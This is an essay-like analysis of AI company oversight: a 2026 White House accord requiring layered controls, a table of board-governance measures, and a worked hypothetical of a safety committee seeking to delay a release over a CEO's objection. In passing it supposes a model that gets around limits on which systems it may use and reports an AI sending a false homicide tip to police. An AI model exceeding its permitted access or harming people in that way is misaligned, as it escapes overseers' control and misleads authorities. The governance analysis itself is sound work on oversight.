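On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

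1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The last two layers would give directors information that does not come from the chief executive. An auditor who checked whether monitoring was "operating as intended" should have caught OpenAI's missing monitors. But the text gives the committee no explicit power to stop a release. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also holds the votes that elect the committee's members.

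The accord is voluntary, and the president called its approach corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories wrote that codifying the accord's steps in law may make sense later. A regulator could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but nobody has tried this with the accord.

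CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start about a month before the standards are due. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January.

The government has also shown that it won't always leave companies to decide for themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, the White House's task force declared that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". A company that depends on federal goodwill may well comply, but government pressure can help a chief executive as easily as constrain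 one.

| Measure | Route it closes | Binding on AI companies? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating chair | Control of the agenda | No | Inexperienced chairs |
| Staggered terms | Sudden replacement of the board | Where the charter says so | Slows removal of bad directors |
| Outside appointment | Choice of members | Yes at OpenAI and Anthropic | Appointers may answer to nobody |
| Veto or approval right | Release over the body's objection | Yes at OpenAI, by an unpublished contract | Delay and deadlock |
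| Own staff and budget | Control of information | OpenAI must supply what is reasonably needed | Friction with researchers |
| Attorneys general | Rewriting the rules | Yes, at OpenAI only | Slow, and seldom well informed |
| Whistleblower protection | Control of information | Yes, under Californian law | Narrow scope, some false alarms |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Control of information | Only by contract | They depend on the company for access |
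| White House accord | Control of information | No | May reassure the public too soon |

### A safety committee and a chief executive disagree

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. Its testers have found that the model sometimes gets around limits on which systems it may use. The chief executive thinks monitoring after release will catch this, and a rival is about to release its own model. The board's four-member safety committee wants two more weeks of tests.

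Anthropic's prospectus, cited by Lévesque, gives its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2bn, or about $122m a day. If a new model raised such a company's revenue by 10%, a two-week delay would cost about $170m, and the company might also lose customers permanently to the rival. A chief executive could therefore object to the delay without being reckless.

The committee gets its two-week delay only if four things happen. It has to learn of the test results in time. Any argument that the matter is outside its remit, for example that the flaw is a question of product quality, has to fail. The committee has to vote for the delay, and its decision has to stand after the chief executive responds. With invented probabilities of 50%, 90%, 48% and 80%, and assuming independence, the chance of a delay is about 17%.

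| Change to the rules | Chance of delay |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17% |
| The committee's staff see all test results, so it learns in time 95% of the time | 33% |
| The release needs the committee's approval, so a tied vote delays it | 30% |
| Both | 56% |
| The chief executive cannot overturn the decision, with no other change | 21% |

The committee's staff and the approval rule matter most here, partly because information and voting had the lowest starting figures. Under an approval rule, the committee also learns that a release is coming, though not what the testers found. A rotating chair would make little difference this week. The accord's committee would get reports but might have no vote.

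If the chief executive can replace the committee's members, as he can at Meta or SpaceX, a delay is less likely to survive his response. If the chance of survival is then 20%, the full set of improvements gives the committee its two weeks only 14% of the time. Outside appointment and fixed terms keep the chance of survival high. Members also vote more freely if they know they will keep their seats.

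A chief executive who loses a committee vote on a release might call it a limited preview or use the model only inside the company, so the committee's power has to cover both. He might also ask the full board to take the decision back. At OpenAI, that would weaken a power that two states have written into an agreement, and their attorneys general could object. At Anthropic, a director would first have to show that the decision belonged to the board.

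The chief executive might also threaten to resign. The outcome would then depend on whether researchers and investors believe the committee. OpenAI's directors gave their staff no examples in 2023 and lost the support of almost all of them within three days. A committee could instead show a failed test, confirmed by an evaluator the chief executive did not choose, and name the date on which it would decide again. It would then be asking people to accept a two-week wait, which is a much easier request than asking them to take its word against his.
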